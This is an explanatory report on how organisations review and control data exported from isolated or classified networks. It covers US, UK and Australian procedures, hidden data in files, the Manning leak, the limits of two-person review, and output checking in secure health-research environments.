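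NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) shifts attention from the device between two networks to managing risk along the whole flow of data, and says that cross domain is "not just a single appliance". It assumes attackers who can find or buy exploits for unknown flaws and chain several together. Considering the entire route seems right against such attackers, because even a perfect guard will pass a file that a compromised computer altered before the release officer signed it.

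Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is withdrawing its original design patterns for importing and exporting data and will replace them over time. The older principles will remain part of its product assurance scheme in the medium term. In May, the NCSC promised template patterns for secure transfer and further practical guidance, so a site designing an export path then had general principles but no new worked pattern to copy.

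Australia still sets specific checks for exports, including those done by hand. The September 2025 version of its rules (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) requires staff to look for unsuitable protective markings. For Secret and Top Secret systems, staff must also validate digital signatures and search all text for keywords. Anything that fails goes into quarantine until someone reviews it.

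### Cost, delay and secrecy

The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls the cost of developing, deploying and supporting a cross-domain solution "substantial" but gives no figures. It expects operating costs to be well above those of other systems of similar size, and says buyers often overlook the cost of cleared staff, specialist administrators, a secure supply chain, and secure transport and disposal. A single component can cost more than $100,000, the figure Story and den Besten give for some commercial diodes. Owl Cyber Defense, a supplier, expects the American requirements to affect cost and performance and to drive some vendors out of the market (*A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*).

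Approval also takes work before the first file can leave. The Department of Defense process starts with a specialist support office. Staff then categorise the system, select, implement and assess security controls, and seek authorisation. Monitoring continues once the system is running. The policy has a separate procedure for urgent operational needs. The Australian guidance advises projects to allow time in their schedules for a failed assessment.

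Arnold found no performance figures for two of the three guards he surveyed. The third could process a zip file about every five minutes, depending on the data. That would be fast enough for the evaluator's notes but might be slow for 3 GB of transcripts split into many archives.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how secure a guard is. The NSA keeps its library of cross-domain standards on Intelink, a set of government networks, so a private company without access cannot compare a product with the full requirements and must rely heavily on suppliers' claims. The secrecy may also deny attackers useful details.

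The Australian guidance suggests asking whether a new cross-domain solution is necessary, since an organisation may be able to use an existing one, reduce its need for transfers, or keep its current transfer procedures, though these may be riskier if nobody filters the content. A developer that hosts one evaluator at a time and exports a few files on Fridays would probably struggle to justify the expense of a permanent guard. It could run many of the same filters on an isolated computer and have a person carry the filtered files out.

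## Carrying files out on reviewed media

Companies that do classified work for the US government must follow a step-by-step procedure when they carry files out by hand. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees these companies, sets out the procedure in version 2.1 of the *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020). DCSA calls a manual export an assured file transfer, formerly known as a trusted download.

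DCSA's web page *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)* still directs contractors to the manual, although FISWG, a contractors' security group in Florida, treated version 2.2 as the current edition in a 2025 briefing.

### Who makes the transfer

Only a data transfer agent may copy files from a classified system to removable media, and DCSA wants each company to have as few agents as possible. Appointing an agent takes three signatures on DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form*. A manager requests the appointment, the agent accepts responsibility, and a security manager or officer certifies that the agent understands the risks and knows the relevant classification guides. A classification guide lists which facts about a programme are classified and at what level.

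*Trusted Download*, the earlier procedure from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, gave the whole job to a "knowledgeable user" who knew the classification guides thoroughly and had training in the risks of file transfers. The 2020 manual divides the work between the agent, who is responsible for the procedure, and a subject matter expert, who makes sure that someone reviews the file and removes everything sensitive about the programme. The division seems sensible, because someone who burns discs every week may not know which details of a radar are secret, and the radar engineer may not know that Word can keep deleted text.

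At an AI developer, the expert would probably be a researcher who worked on the model, using a guide that covers topics such as its architecture and training data. They should recognise trade secrets that a word filter would miss.

Exports also require two-person integrity, meaning that two authorised people are physically present from start to finish. DCSA distinguishes this from dual authorisation, in which each person controls a different part of the process. Only the security manager or a delegate can enable writing to removable media, and only the agent can then write the files. Dual authorisation prevents a dishonest agent from starting alone, and two-person integrity makes it harder to slip an extra file onto the disc, but neither rule requires both people to read the files.

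### From request to labelled disc

If these rules applied to the evaluator's files, the evaluator would request the transfer and give a reason, since DCSA requires a documented justification. The agent would then make an empty folder on the high-side computer and copy the requested files into it. Starting with an empty folder helps prevent the agent from accidentally exporting a neighbouring file.

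The next step is usually to convert the files to a format DCSA authorises: plain text, HTML (the format of web pages), or JPEG, BMP or GIF images. The notes and the table of scores would become plain text. The test program's source code is already plain text, so it could go as it is. A reviewer cannot read a compiled program, so it could not be sent, and the recipient has to compile it again from the reviewed source code. To use any other format, such as PDF, a contractor must describe it in the system's security plan and get approval from the official who authorises the system.

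A reviewer then reads every file in full. The reviewer also checks file names and links, because a file named after a secret project could reveal the project. Finally, the reviewer has to consider whether the files reveal more together than they do separately, as Landwehr's statue and caption did.

For Unix systems, DCSA suggests reading text files in a program such as a hex editor, which displays every byte. The reviewer must assume that any unintelligible data is classified. This stops an insider from getting an encrypted file through review just because nobody can tell what it contains. Compressed archives must be decompressed before transfer for the same reason.

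The agent copies the approved files onto a factory-fresh disc and write-protects it as soon as copying ends. The agent then lists the disc's contents to check for extra files and compares each copy with its original. If the disc contains anything unintended, it counts as classified and nobody may use it for another such transfer.

Custody rules apply from the moment the agent writes the disc. By default, anything written on a classified system takes the highest classification of any data on that system, and staff must label and store it accordingly. The agent can apply a lower label only after the transfer procedure is complete. Leaving the disc on a desk before then is therefore a security violation, even if every file on it turns out to be harmless.

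Finally, the agent records the date, the requester, the file names and formats, the classification, the source and destination, the number of copies, and the names of both people present. An investigator who finds one disc can use the number of copies to determine whether to look for others.

The log is not required to include a digest of the files, so it could not show whether someone had swapped the disc on the way to the door. Recording a SHA-256 digest would be an easy improvement, since the recipient could recompute it from the disc and compare it with the log.

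Compromised software is a larger weakness, because the programs that display, copy and compare the files can all run on the same high-side computer. Checking the finished disc on a separate computer that is never connected to the classified network would help, but DCSA's procedure does not require this.

### Data that a reader does not see

Many of the instructions deal with hidden content in Microsoft Office files. The evaluator's notes might read "The model failed 12 tests" while the file still contains a deleted explanation of how the developer trained the model. Before converting a Word file, the reviewer can display hidden text and tracked changes, then read the comments, footnotes, headers and file properties. The properties (the file's metadata) may include a project title that appears nowhere in the text.

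Some deleted text does not appear even with every display option on. Word once had a "Fast Save" feature that added recent edits to the end of a file without rewriting the rest, so deleted passages stayed in the file. DCSA's remedy is to save the document again in an approved format.

Normally the agent converts a file before the reviewer reads it, but slides are reviewed first because they can have several layers, which conversion to an image merges permanently. The reviewer separates the objects on the original slide and moves them around to see what lies underneath. This is worth doing because a slide may contain text one shade lighter than its background. A reader would not notice the text, but a BMP image would preserve it exactly, and anyone could make it visible by raising the contrast. A chart may also contain the whole spreadsheet behind it, so the reviewer has to open its data.

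Even the approved formats have places to hide things. A GIF can contain many frames, and some viewers show only the first. A cropped JPEG may still contain a small preview of the uncropped picture. A web page can contain comments that a browser does not display, so it is safer to read its source as plain text.

The instructions are dated. The 2020 manual repeats much of the older procedure almost word for word, still suggests Netscape for viewing GIFs, and refers to Word menus that Microsoft replaced in 2007. A careful agent would have to work out the modern equivalents and might miss new places where data can be hidden in files from later versions.

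The disc can also hold data that does not belong to any visible file. Computers allot storage in fixed blocks, often of 4,096 bytes. A 5,000-byte file takes two blocks, which leaves 3,192 bytes unused, or about a page of text. According to the Defense Security Service, some old operating systems, including Windows 95, could fill this slack space with fragments of classified data from the computer's memory. Opening the file would not reveal the fragments, but anyone who examined the raw disc could read them. Using a new disc would not prevent this, because the computer wrote the fragments along with the file, so contractors had to use an approved copying program.

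Using a new disc avoids carrying out old data by accident. Deleting a file usually removes only its directory entry, and the contents stay until something overwrites them, so a reused drive that looks empty may still contain secrets.

Write-once discs protect the files after the review, because nobody can alter what is already on them. DCSA requires fresh, write-protected media but does not require write-once discs. A write-once disc can still accept more files until the agent closes it, and a later recording session can hide earlier files from the directory without erasing them. The agent should therefore write everything in one session, close the disc and then check it.

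Using each disc only once also protects the high side, because a disc that never returns cannot bring a virus back. In November 2008, US Strategic Command banned USB flash media after a virus spread through military networks, according to Defense One's *Air Force bans use of removable media, under threat of court martial* (2010).

The Defense Security Service considered only one method of removing unclassified information "SAFE", which was to print it, have a knowledgeable user review the paper, and scan it into the other system. The printout does not carry over tracked changes, metadata or slack space. This method would suit the evaluator's six pages of notes. It would be more awkward for the test program, because scanning software might confuse the digit 1 with the letter l, and for the transcripts, which would fill about a million pages.

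DCSA's current manual does not count printing followed by an expert's review as an assured file transfer. This seems to exempt paper from the two-person rule. Such an exemption is hard to justify because a printed page can carry the same secret as a text file.

### Reading a fifth of the pages

Under the older procedure, reviewers had to check at least 20% of a large printout and read electronic files in full.

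Suppose a reviewer reads 100 pages, chosen at random, of a 500-page printout. If k of the 500 pages contain a secret, the chance of finding at least one of them is approximately

1 − 0.8ᵏ.

The chance is 20% for one page, 49% for three and 89% for ten. It passes 95% only when 14 pages contain secrets.

Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find an error that runs through a whole document, such as the wrong classification in every header. The 2006 contractor rules allowed approved sampling techniques for roughly this purpose, to verify the markings on large volumes of output. But sampling can easily miss a single bad paragraph, which is what an honest author is most likely to overlook.

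These figures also depend on random selection, which the 20% rule did not require. If the reviewer reads one whole 100-page volume out of five instead of random pages, the chance of finding a ten-page secret appendix in one of the volumes falls from 89% to 20%. A dishonest insider who knew that the reviewer always started at page one could put the appendix at the end. Sampling is even worse at detecting aggregation. If two pages are secret only in combination, a random sample has about a 4% chance of including both.

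DCSA's current transfer procedures contain no 20% figure. DCSA instructs reviewers to examine all the files, "not just random samples", and calls for a comprehensive review of printouts without giving a percentage. Reviewing everything is safer but makes bulk exports impractical, since even a 20% sample of the evaluator's transcripts would take one person more than three years to read. DCSA recommends automated review tools over manual checklists as a best practice, but on free text these tools have the same weaknesses as a guard's filters.

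### Signed approval in Australia

Australia's Information Security Manual covers who approves a file in more detail than how to examine it. The table lists the main controls for manual exports in the June 2026 edition of the relevant chapter, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026). The first four apply to Secret and Top Secret systems, and the quarantine rule applies to systems at every level.

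| Control | Requirement | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| ISM-0664 | A trustworthy source reviews and authorises data before export | A user decides alone to take data out |
| ISM-0665 | The chief information security officer verifies and authorises each trustworthy source | A user picks a friendly reviewer |
| ISM-0675 | The trustworthy source digitally signs the authorised data | Someone changes or replaces a file after approval |
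| ISM-0669 | At export, staff validate the signature and search all text for keywords | An unapproved file leaves, or the reviewer has overlooked an obvious term |
| ISM-1779 | Data that fails a check stays in quarantine until someone reviews it and decides on release | A user ignores a warning and exports the file anyway |

The Australian signature check can detect changes that the American comparison misses. Suppose malicious software alters the evaluator's notes after an expert approves them but before the agent copies them to a disc. The American comparison would find that the disc matches the file on the computer, because both contain the alteration. The Australian check would detect the alteration, unless the malicious software could also use the reviewer's private key or interfere with the program that checks signatures.

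The Australian chapter is less strict in other respects. It does not require two people to be present or limit exports to a list of simple formats, although a separate chapter covers removable media. A trustworthy source can also be a "service", which appears to allow software to approve exports without a person reading them. That could make the evaluator's transcripts manageable, but the approval would be only as reliable as the software's ability to recognise trade secrets.

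The Australian Signals Directorate also requires procedures to keep data marked for Australian eyes only, in text or any other format, off unsuitable foreign systems. Two systems may hold data at the same classification level but serve people from different countries, so a file's classification level alone does not determine where it may go.

Organisations must log every import and export. Ideally, the log records who authorised each transfer, what was moved, where, when, why and how. Someone must verify the whole log at least monthly for Secret and Top Secret systems, and part of it at least monthly for other systems. A theft may go unnoticed for weeks between checks, but the checks could expose an insider who takes a little at a time.

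### The Manning leak

All these reviews depend on people submitting their files. Chelsea Manning, then known as Bradley, was a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq who gave WikiLeaks over 700,000 government documents, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *FPF Publishes Leaked Audio of Bradley Manning's Statement* (2013). The documents included State Department cables, and Manning also gave WikiLeaks a video of an American helicopter attack in Baghdad. Manning took responsibility for the disclosures at a military hearing in February 2013 (Aftergood, *Bradley Manning Takes Responsibility*, 2013).

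The cables were on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information up to Secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011) explains that investigators suspected Manning of downloading them, along with other classified material, and writing them to a compact disc. Manning's work gave access to the network and the computer could write discs, so copying them this way required no outside attack.

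The most important missing control was probably a lock on the disc drive. A stricter review would have made no difference, because an insider who wants to leak documents would not submit them for review. A two-person rule would have helped only if the computer had blocked writing to disc until a second person approved.

Teresa Takai, the Defense Department's chief information officer, told the Senate about two internal studies that followed the leak. According to DVIDS, a military news service, the studies found that forward-deployed units relied too heavily on removable media and that the department had limited means of monitoring what users did on classified networks. Better monitoring might have revealed the copying in progress, but it would not have prevented the first disc from leaving.

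Another possible remedy was to give fewer people access to the files. The Defense Department removed the State Department's cables from SIPRNet, according to Serbu, a reporter at Federal News Network. Unlike a lock on the disc drive, restricting access also protects against someone who copies documents by hand or photographs the screen. But analysts who have a good use for the documents lose them too.

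### From the 2010 order to the 2026 checklist

US Cyber Command, which defends military networks, issued Communications Tasking Order 10-133 on 27 November 2010. *ITA Notification*, an Army notice about the order, told staff to disable writing to removable media on SIPRNet immediately. It warned that unauthorised transfers "routinely occur" on classified networks.

On 3 December, an Air Force order banned personnel from using removable media on SIPRNet, under threat of court martial. SlashGear's *US Military Force Removable Media Lock-Down To Prevent WikiLeaks Sequel* reports that the order said the ban could delay operations. It also mentions Defense Department insiders who claimed that daily routines had hardly changed, which suggests that threatening punishment was less reliable than disabling drives.

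Takai said the department had disabled writing to removable media on 88% of the computers on its secret network, according to Serbu. On computers that could still write, new security software was to report each write and each unauthorised attempt in real time. The remaining 12% still matter because one computer with a working disc drive is enough for a large leak. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported that the department had also set up its first formal programme to assess compliance with the rules on access to classified networks.

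Contractors connected to SIPRNet had to stop all transfers until they had approved procedures. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* listed the steps. Contractors disabled writing on each computer, tested that it was off, and obtained a letter in which the government customer accepted the risk of letting named employees write discs. Their logbooks had to include each document's size, who wanted it, and the serial number of the computer that wrote it, which would help an investigator trace a disc or notice an unusually large transfer. If staff used flash media, they also had to scan it with a file-sanitising tool from the NSA.

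A later version of the order, 10-133A, is still part of the military's security inspections. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026) reproduces the relevant entry from a checklist dated 17 June 2026, which tells inspectors to confirm five things:

- All computers connected to SIPRNet have writing to removable media disabled by default.
- Staff can enable writing only with specific approval, through device-control software.
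- The official who authorises the system has approved each person who may transfer data.
- The security manager keeps a list of those people.
- The same official has approved written procedures for using removable media.

The checklist rates a failure as medium severity. It covers fixed facilities in combat zones and exempts only urgent, short-term operations where such facilities are not yet available or usable. The exemption seems narrow enough that the rule still applies to most established forward bases.

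The five checks control who can write a disc. The review of the disc's contents, the log and any limit on volume depend on each site's written procedures. An approved person with an enabled drive could still copy far more than the job required unless those procedures or the real-time reports stopped it.

An AI developer could adopt the same default without buying a guard. It would disable writing to removable media on every computer in the isolated environment, including the evaluator's, and enable a single drive only when the agent and a second person are both there for Friday's transfer.

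## What a second reviewer adds

People use "two-person rule" for several arrangements that protect against different things. The second person might read every page of the evaluator's notes, or might only watch the agent burn the disc.

The American rules for discs use two-person integrity, where two people must be present, and dual authorisation, where neither can complete a release alone. Neither rule requires both people to read the files. In independent review, two people each read the files and record a decision before learning what the other decided. In primed review, one person reads the files and shares the result with another, who confirms it. The term "primed" comes from research on checking medicines in hospitals, where what one nurse says may influence the nurse who checks.

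| Arrangement | Honest mistake | Dishonest insider | Compromised software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person integrity | Catches visible slips, such as picking up the wrong disc | Makes it harder to add files unseen | No help, since neither person can see what the software does |
| Dual authorisation | Little help unless the approvers also read the files | Stops one person from releasing files alone | Stops malicious software on one computer from approving a release, if the second person approves on another |
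| Independent review | Catches problems that one reader overlooks | Helps if the insider cannot choose or persuade the other reviewer | Helps only if the reviewers use separate computers and software |
| Primed review | Helps less, because the second reader tends to follow the first | Little help if the insider reads first | No help if both people look at the same screen |

An auditor may not be able to tell from the log whether the second reviewer worked independently or was primed by the first, because both kinds of review can leave the same two signatures on a form.

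### The arithmetic of two readings

Suppose that either reviewer can block a file. A problem then gets out only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If each reviewer misses 20% of problems and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Out of 100 files with a problem, the first reviewer stops 80, the second stops 16 of the remaining 20, and 4 leave the network.

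Two reviewers' misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because the problems that one careful reader misses tend to be the difficult ones. If the first reviewer misses 20 of 100 problems and the second misses 70% of those, 14 get past both and the second reading catches only six.

The second reviewer in that example may be just as good as the first. Someone who misses 14 of the 20 difficult problems and six of the other 80 also misses 20% overall. Testing the reviewers separately would therefore give a site the same scores whether the pair lets through 4% of problems or 14%. To measure the pair's miss rate, the site has to give both reviewers the same files and count the problems that both miss.

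A second reviewer adds nothing if the two reviewers collude or if neither can see the problem. For example, both may be unaware that the number of layers in the model is a trade secret, or their software may not display a hidden spreadsheet. A third reviewer with the same knowledge and software would not help either.

The rule for settling disagreements also matters. If either reviewer's approval were enough to release a file, two independent reviewers would let through 36% of problems, more than one reviewer would alone. Letting either reviewer block a file avoids this but stops more harmless files. If each wrongly blocks 5% of harmless files, again independently, together they block almost 10%.

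### Do two readings miss the same things?

*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people miss the same target twice. People looked for a letter T among Ls and saw each display twice, shuffled among hundreds of others. With 18 letters in the display, they missed 41% of the Ts the first time, 36% the second time and 20% both times. If the misses had been independent, people would have missed about 15% both times. On the second look, they therefore missed about half of the Ts they had missed on the first, which falls between the two cases in the arithmetic above. The same person looked both times, so the figure for two different people could be higher or lower.

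The T in that experiment was easy to recognise once someone pointed it out. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses repeat more often when the target is hard to see. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people searched displays that could contain two Ts, again seeing each display twice. They missed a T on both viewings in 4.8% of displays when both Ts stood out clearly from the background, and in 17.8% when one was faint.

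A code name left in the evaluator's table of scores is like the clear T, since any reviewer who notices it will recognise it. A second reading should catch many such slips. A trade secret in ordinary prose is more like the faint T, and two reviewers who learned from the same classification guide may both read it and approve it. Pairing people with different knowledge, such as a researcher who trained the model and a specialist in file formats, would probably help, though these experiments did not test that.

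### Rare problems

Most files that honest people submit for export are presumably harmless, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) called people's performance in searches for rare targets "disturbingly inaccurate". According to Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, participants in that study looked for pictures of tools and missed 7% when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Even if two reviewers' misses were independent, an increase in each reviewer's miss rate from 7% to 30% would raise the share of problems that both miss from about 0.5% to 9%.

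Many later studies have repeated the finding. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not clearly change. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every answer whether they were right. File reviewers seldom get such feedback, so experiments that gave it may overstate the effect for them. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals favoured striking results.

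One kind of problem can be rare even if problems in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who often catches code names in the text may overlook a secret in the file properties because they have never seen one there.

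Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many people had seen the target but answered too quickly, and could correct themselves if allowed to. Kunar and colleagues report that in harder searches such corrections reduce the effect but don't remove it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. That seems the greater danger for file review, because someone reading six pages of notes doesn't have to answer within seconds. Still, letting reviewers withdraw an approval until the agent burns the disc would take little effort.

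Pairs are better than individuals at finding rare targets, at least when the target is easy to recognise. Kunar and colleagues gave students 1,000 breast X-rays, including 20 to which the experimenters had added a tumour. The students searched alone, in pairs who sat together and agreed on an answer, or in pairs who sat in separate rooms, where an alarm from either person counted. Both kinds of pair missed fewer tumours than individuals, and the pairs in separate rooms missed none. That result came from a search for a single tumour image the students had already seen, so the gain is probably smaller for reviewers looking for an unfamiliar secret.

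An earlier experiment with X-rays of luggage was less encouraging. Kunar and colleagues describe it as showing a small benefit from searching in pairs. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite it as evidence that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too, which would make the benefit small.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, which provides evidence from real work. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, covers 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. Across all the studies, nurses followed it between 52% and 97% of the time. An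 older comparison, which *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites as a classic, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. Its researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

The most detailed figures come from *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021). Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses and noted how each check took place. A reviewer who did not know what kind of check each dose had received then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

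- 36 (1.0%) received an independent check.
- 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed check.
- 231 (6.5%) received an incomplete check or none.

When double-checking was mandatory, it had no significant association with errors. The estimate was 11% lower odds of an error, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses could choose whether to double-check, the doses they checked had 29% lower odds of an error, a significant difference. However, more careful nurses may have chosen to check more often. The study shows that primed checking did little in the mandatory group, but that group had only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works.

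Nurses had practical reasons to take the shortcut. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, calls primed checks "performative at best" and traces them to a rule that two nurses must sign. One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the check was unnecessary made nurses less likely to follow the rule.

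The error rates are weak evidence about file review. A nurse compares a drug, a dose and a name with a written order, which is closer to comparing a finished disc with the approved list of files than to judging whether a paragraph gives away a secret. Reviewers probably do develop the same habits, because a busy export desk that requires two signatures gives its staff the same reasons to sign without reading. Reviewers may also face someone who is deliberately hiding things from them, which these hospital studies and search experiments did not test.

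The evidence here comes from hospitals and laboratories. None of it shows how often reviewers of classified media miss something, so the 20% in the arithmetic is an assumption. It is unclear whether any government has published that rate.

### Making the second review count

The most direct remedy is to hide the first reviewer's name, comments and decision until the second reviewer has recorded their own. The argument for this rests mainly on the arithmetic and on what nurses did when they knew the first answer. Kunar and colleagues found no significant difference in misses between pairs in the same room and pairs in separate rooms, but they did not test primed review, since nobody in the shared room had already approved the image. Asking the second reviewer to write down what each file contains would also make it harder to sign without reading.

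A file's author should not choose either reviewer. Australia's rules require the chief information security officer to approve reviewers, but an author could still pick the most lenient person on the approved list. It would be safer to have someone else assign the reviewers or to draw them at random. A junior reviewer may also hesitate to contradict a manager. None of the studies above measured how much difference the choice of reviewer makes.

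Planted test items have more evidence behind them. Airports, for example, insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Chen and Howe compared two ways of spending the same amount of effort. In one, pairs of people searched images, 4% of which contained a target. In the other, only one person initially searched each image, and the time saved was spent on extra images that always contained a target, raising the overall rate to 44%. Searchers received feedback on the extra images. They found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not clearly improve. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

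Short bursts of practice have had better results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and other colleagues tried, including pairs of searchers, and reports that only one improved the detection of rare targets. As Chen and Howe describe that remedy, the experimenters interrupted a series of 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which contained a target, with ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained one. They gave feedback only during the bursts. Misses fell to the level usual for common targets, though false alarms rose. Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of laboratory staff who look for cervical cancer, found that the bursts also made people better at telling targets from harmless images.

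An export desk may accept more false alarms than a cancer clinic can, since wrongly blocking a file usually leads to a delay and another reading. But it would struggle to match Chen and Howe's rate of 44%. If one real file in 100 has a problem, the desk would need to plant about 77 bad files for every 100 real ones. A short practice session before each Friday's review, with answers at the end, seems more realistic.

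Planting even a few files with known problems would let a site measure how often its reviewers catch them. A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 has an estimated detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94%. If both reviewers receive the same planted files, the site can also count how many both miss, and about 100 files would usually be enough to tell a joint miss rate of 4% from one of 14%. The planted secrets should be invented, and someone has to remove the files before export whatever the reviewers decide. The results cover only the kinds of problem the planters thought of, so a good score does not show that the pair would catch a clever insider.

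Rotating reviewers makes collusion harder and may stop a pair from settling into primed checks. But a new reviewer does not know what was exported last week and could release a caption after a colleague has released the picture it describes, so rotation needs a searchable log of earlier exports. The two reviewers can also read the files in opposite orders, so that they are not both tired when they reach the same file. Kunar and colleagues found that this made no difference to misses, and an earlier randomised trial in British breast screening found no effect on the number of cancers detected.

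Small submissions give a reviewer less to search at once. In the 2024 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed more Ts when the screen showed 36 letters than when it showed 18, and they missed 31% of Ts in crowded clusters compared with 22% of those spaced apart. Searching for letters on a screen is a weak guide to reviewing pages of prose. A dishonest insider could exploit a size limit by spreading a secret over several submissions, so the same reviewer should see the related parts together at some point.

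A second reviewer would need another half-hour to read the evaluator's six pages, which is little time for a blind check. Reading the transcripts again would take another seventeen years, so a second reviewer is practical only for the part of the export that one person could already read in full.

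## Output checking in secure research environments

Many health services and statistical offices let outside researchers analyse confidential records inside a secure environment, and check only what the researchers want to take out. Output checking is the review of these results for confidential information before they leave. Most of the results are tables, graphs and statistics, so a reviewer can check them partly by counting.

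### The Five Safes

Most such environments follow a framework called the Five Safes. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, list its parts:

- **Safe data:** researchers get records without names or other direct identifiers, and no more detail than they need.
- **Safe projects:** someone has approved the project as an appropriate use of the data.
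- **Safe people:** the researchers have training and permission to use the data.
- **Safe settings:** the environment prevents unauthorised use, and data can enter or leave only through approved channels.
- **Safe outputs:** staff screen the results and release only those that reveal nothing confidential.

Each part is meant to limit the damage if another fails. For example, if a checker overlooks a table that describes a single patient, the table at least does not contain the patient's name. The first four also affect what checkers expect to find. Trained researchers with approved projects produce the results, so checkers mostly look for honest mistakes.

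### One request through OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY is a platform for analysing health records, and the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford helps run it. Researchers write programs that run on the records, but they see only the results.

The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes how researchers request the release of their results. A researcher who wants to release a table of strokes by age group, for example, first views it inside the secure environment, using a tool called Airlock, and checks it for disclosure. If the oldest group contains only four strokes, the researcher might merge it with the next-youngest group. They then fill in a form explaining what each file shows and what they have done to protect patients. The form also includes an instruction to request as few files as possible.

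Staff log the request and assign two output checkers, who review the files independently inside the environment. According to the Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service*, each checker gives every file one of three grades:

- **Approve:** the file is safe to release.
- **Approve subject to change:** this type of file is acceptable, but the researcher has to fix a problem and submit it again.
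- **Reject:** the platform does not release this type of file. Results for individual doctors' practices are an example.

Once both checkers approve a file, a trained checker releases it to a website where members of the project can download it.

Checkers must pass an assessment that includes sample requests and an essay question. Their training also covers how to deal with researchers who are unhappy about a rejection. Checkers have no direct access to the raw records, so they cannot easily confirm that a column headed "strokes" counts strokes.

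The Bennett Institute reported in 2025 that checkers had dealt with most requests in fewer than seven days and that most checks took under 30 minutes. These figures do not show how many problems both checkers missed. Northern Ireland's health data service, the Honest Broker Service, allows up to 20 working days for final results and five for conference abstracts, according to its *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026), though typical requests may be quicker.

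OpenSAFELY tracks requests on GitHub, a website for software projects, partly because its comments let checkers talk to each other easily. However, a checker who reads a colleague's comments before grading a file is no longer grading it independently.

### Small counts and other giveaways

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods for preventing statistics from revealing facts about individuals. The most common method is a minimum count. The Honest Broker Service requires every cell of a table to describe at least 10 people, apart from cells that count missing data. It allows a zero only if no other number was possible, as with COVID-19 vaccinations in 2018. Other zeros can reveal facts about individuals, as when a table shows that no one in a small town earns more than a certain amount and so discloses a limit on every resident's income.

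A table can pass the minimum count and still reveal too much. Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, give two invented examples. In one, a table reports that 90% of 20 men with diabetes lack a genetic marker. A reader can work out that two men have it, although that number isn't shown. In the other, all 20 men with diabetes have a body mass index above 25. Anyone who knows that a man with diabetes was in the study can then tell that he is overweight, however many men the group contains.

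Totals need another test, because one or two large contributors can dominate them. Suppose that 12 companies have combined sales of £100 million, and the largest two account for £50 million and £43 million. The total passes a minimum count of 10. But the largest company can subtract its own sales and learn that its main rival sold at most £50 million, which is fairly close to the actual £43 million. A common rule blocks a total if the two largest contributors make up 90% or more of it, and here they make up 93%.

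Regressions, which estimate how one quantity varies with others, are usually safer, but a model with almost as many coefficients as people can reproduce the original data. Checkers therefore usually require at least 10 residual degrees of freedom, which in a simple linear regression is the number of people minus the number of coefficients. A regression on 811 records with four coefficients has 807 and passes easily.

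### Subtracting one table from another

These tests examine one table at a time, and differencing can defeat them by comparing two or more tables. Suppose one researcher publishes the first row of this invented table in March, and another publishes the second row in June. Both rows describe the same patients at one doctor's practice.

| Group | With depression | Without depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
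| All patients | 58 | 240 | 298 |
| Patients who have never had a kidney transplant | 57 | 240 | 297 |

Every count is well above 10, but subtracting the second row from the first shows that exactly one patient has had a transplant and that this patient has depression. A neighbour who knows about the transplant could therefore learn of the depression from these two rows.

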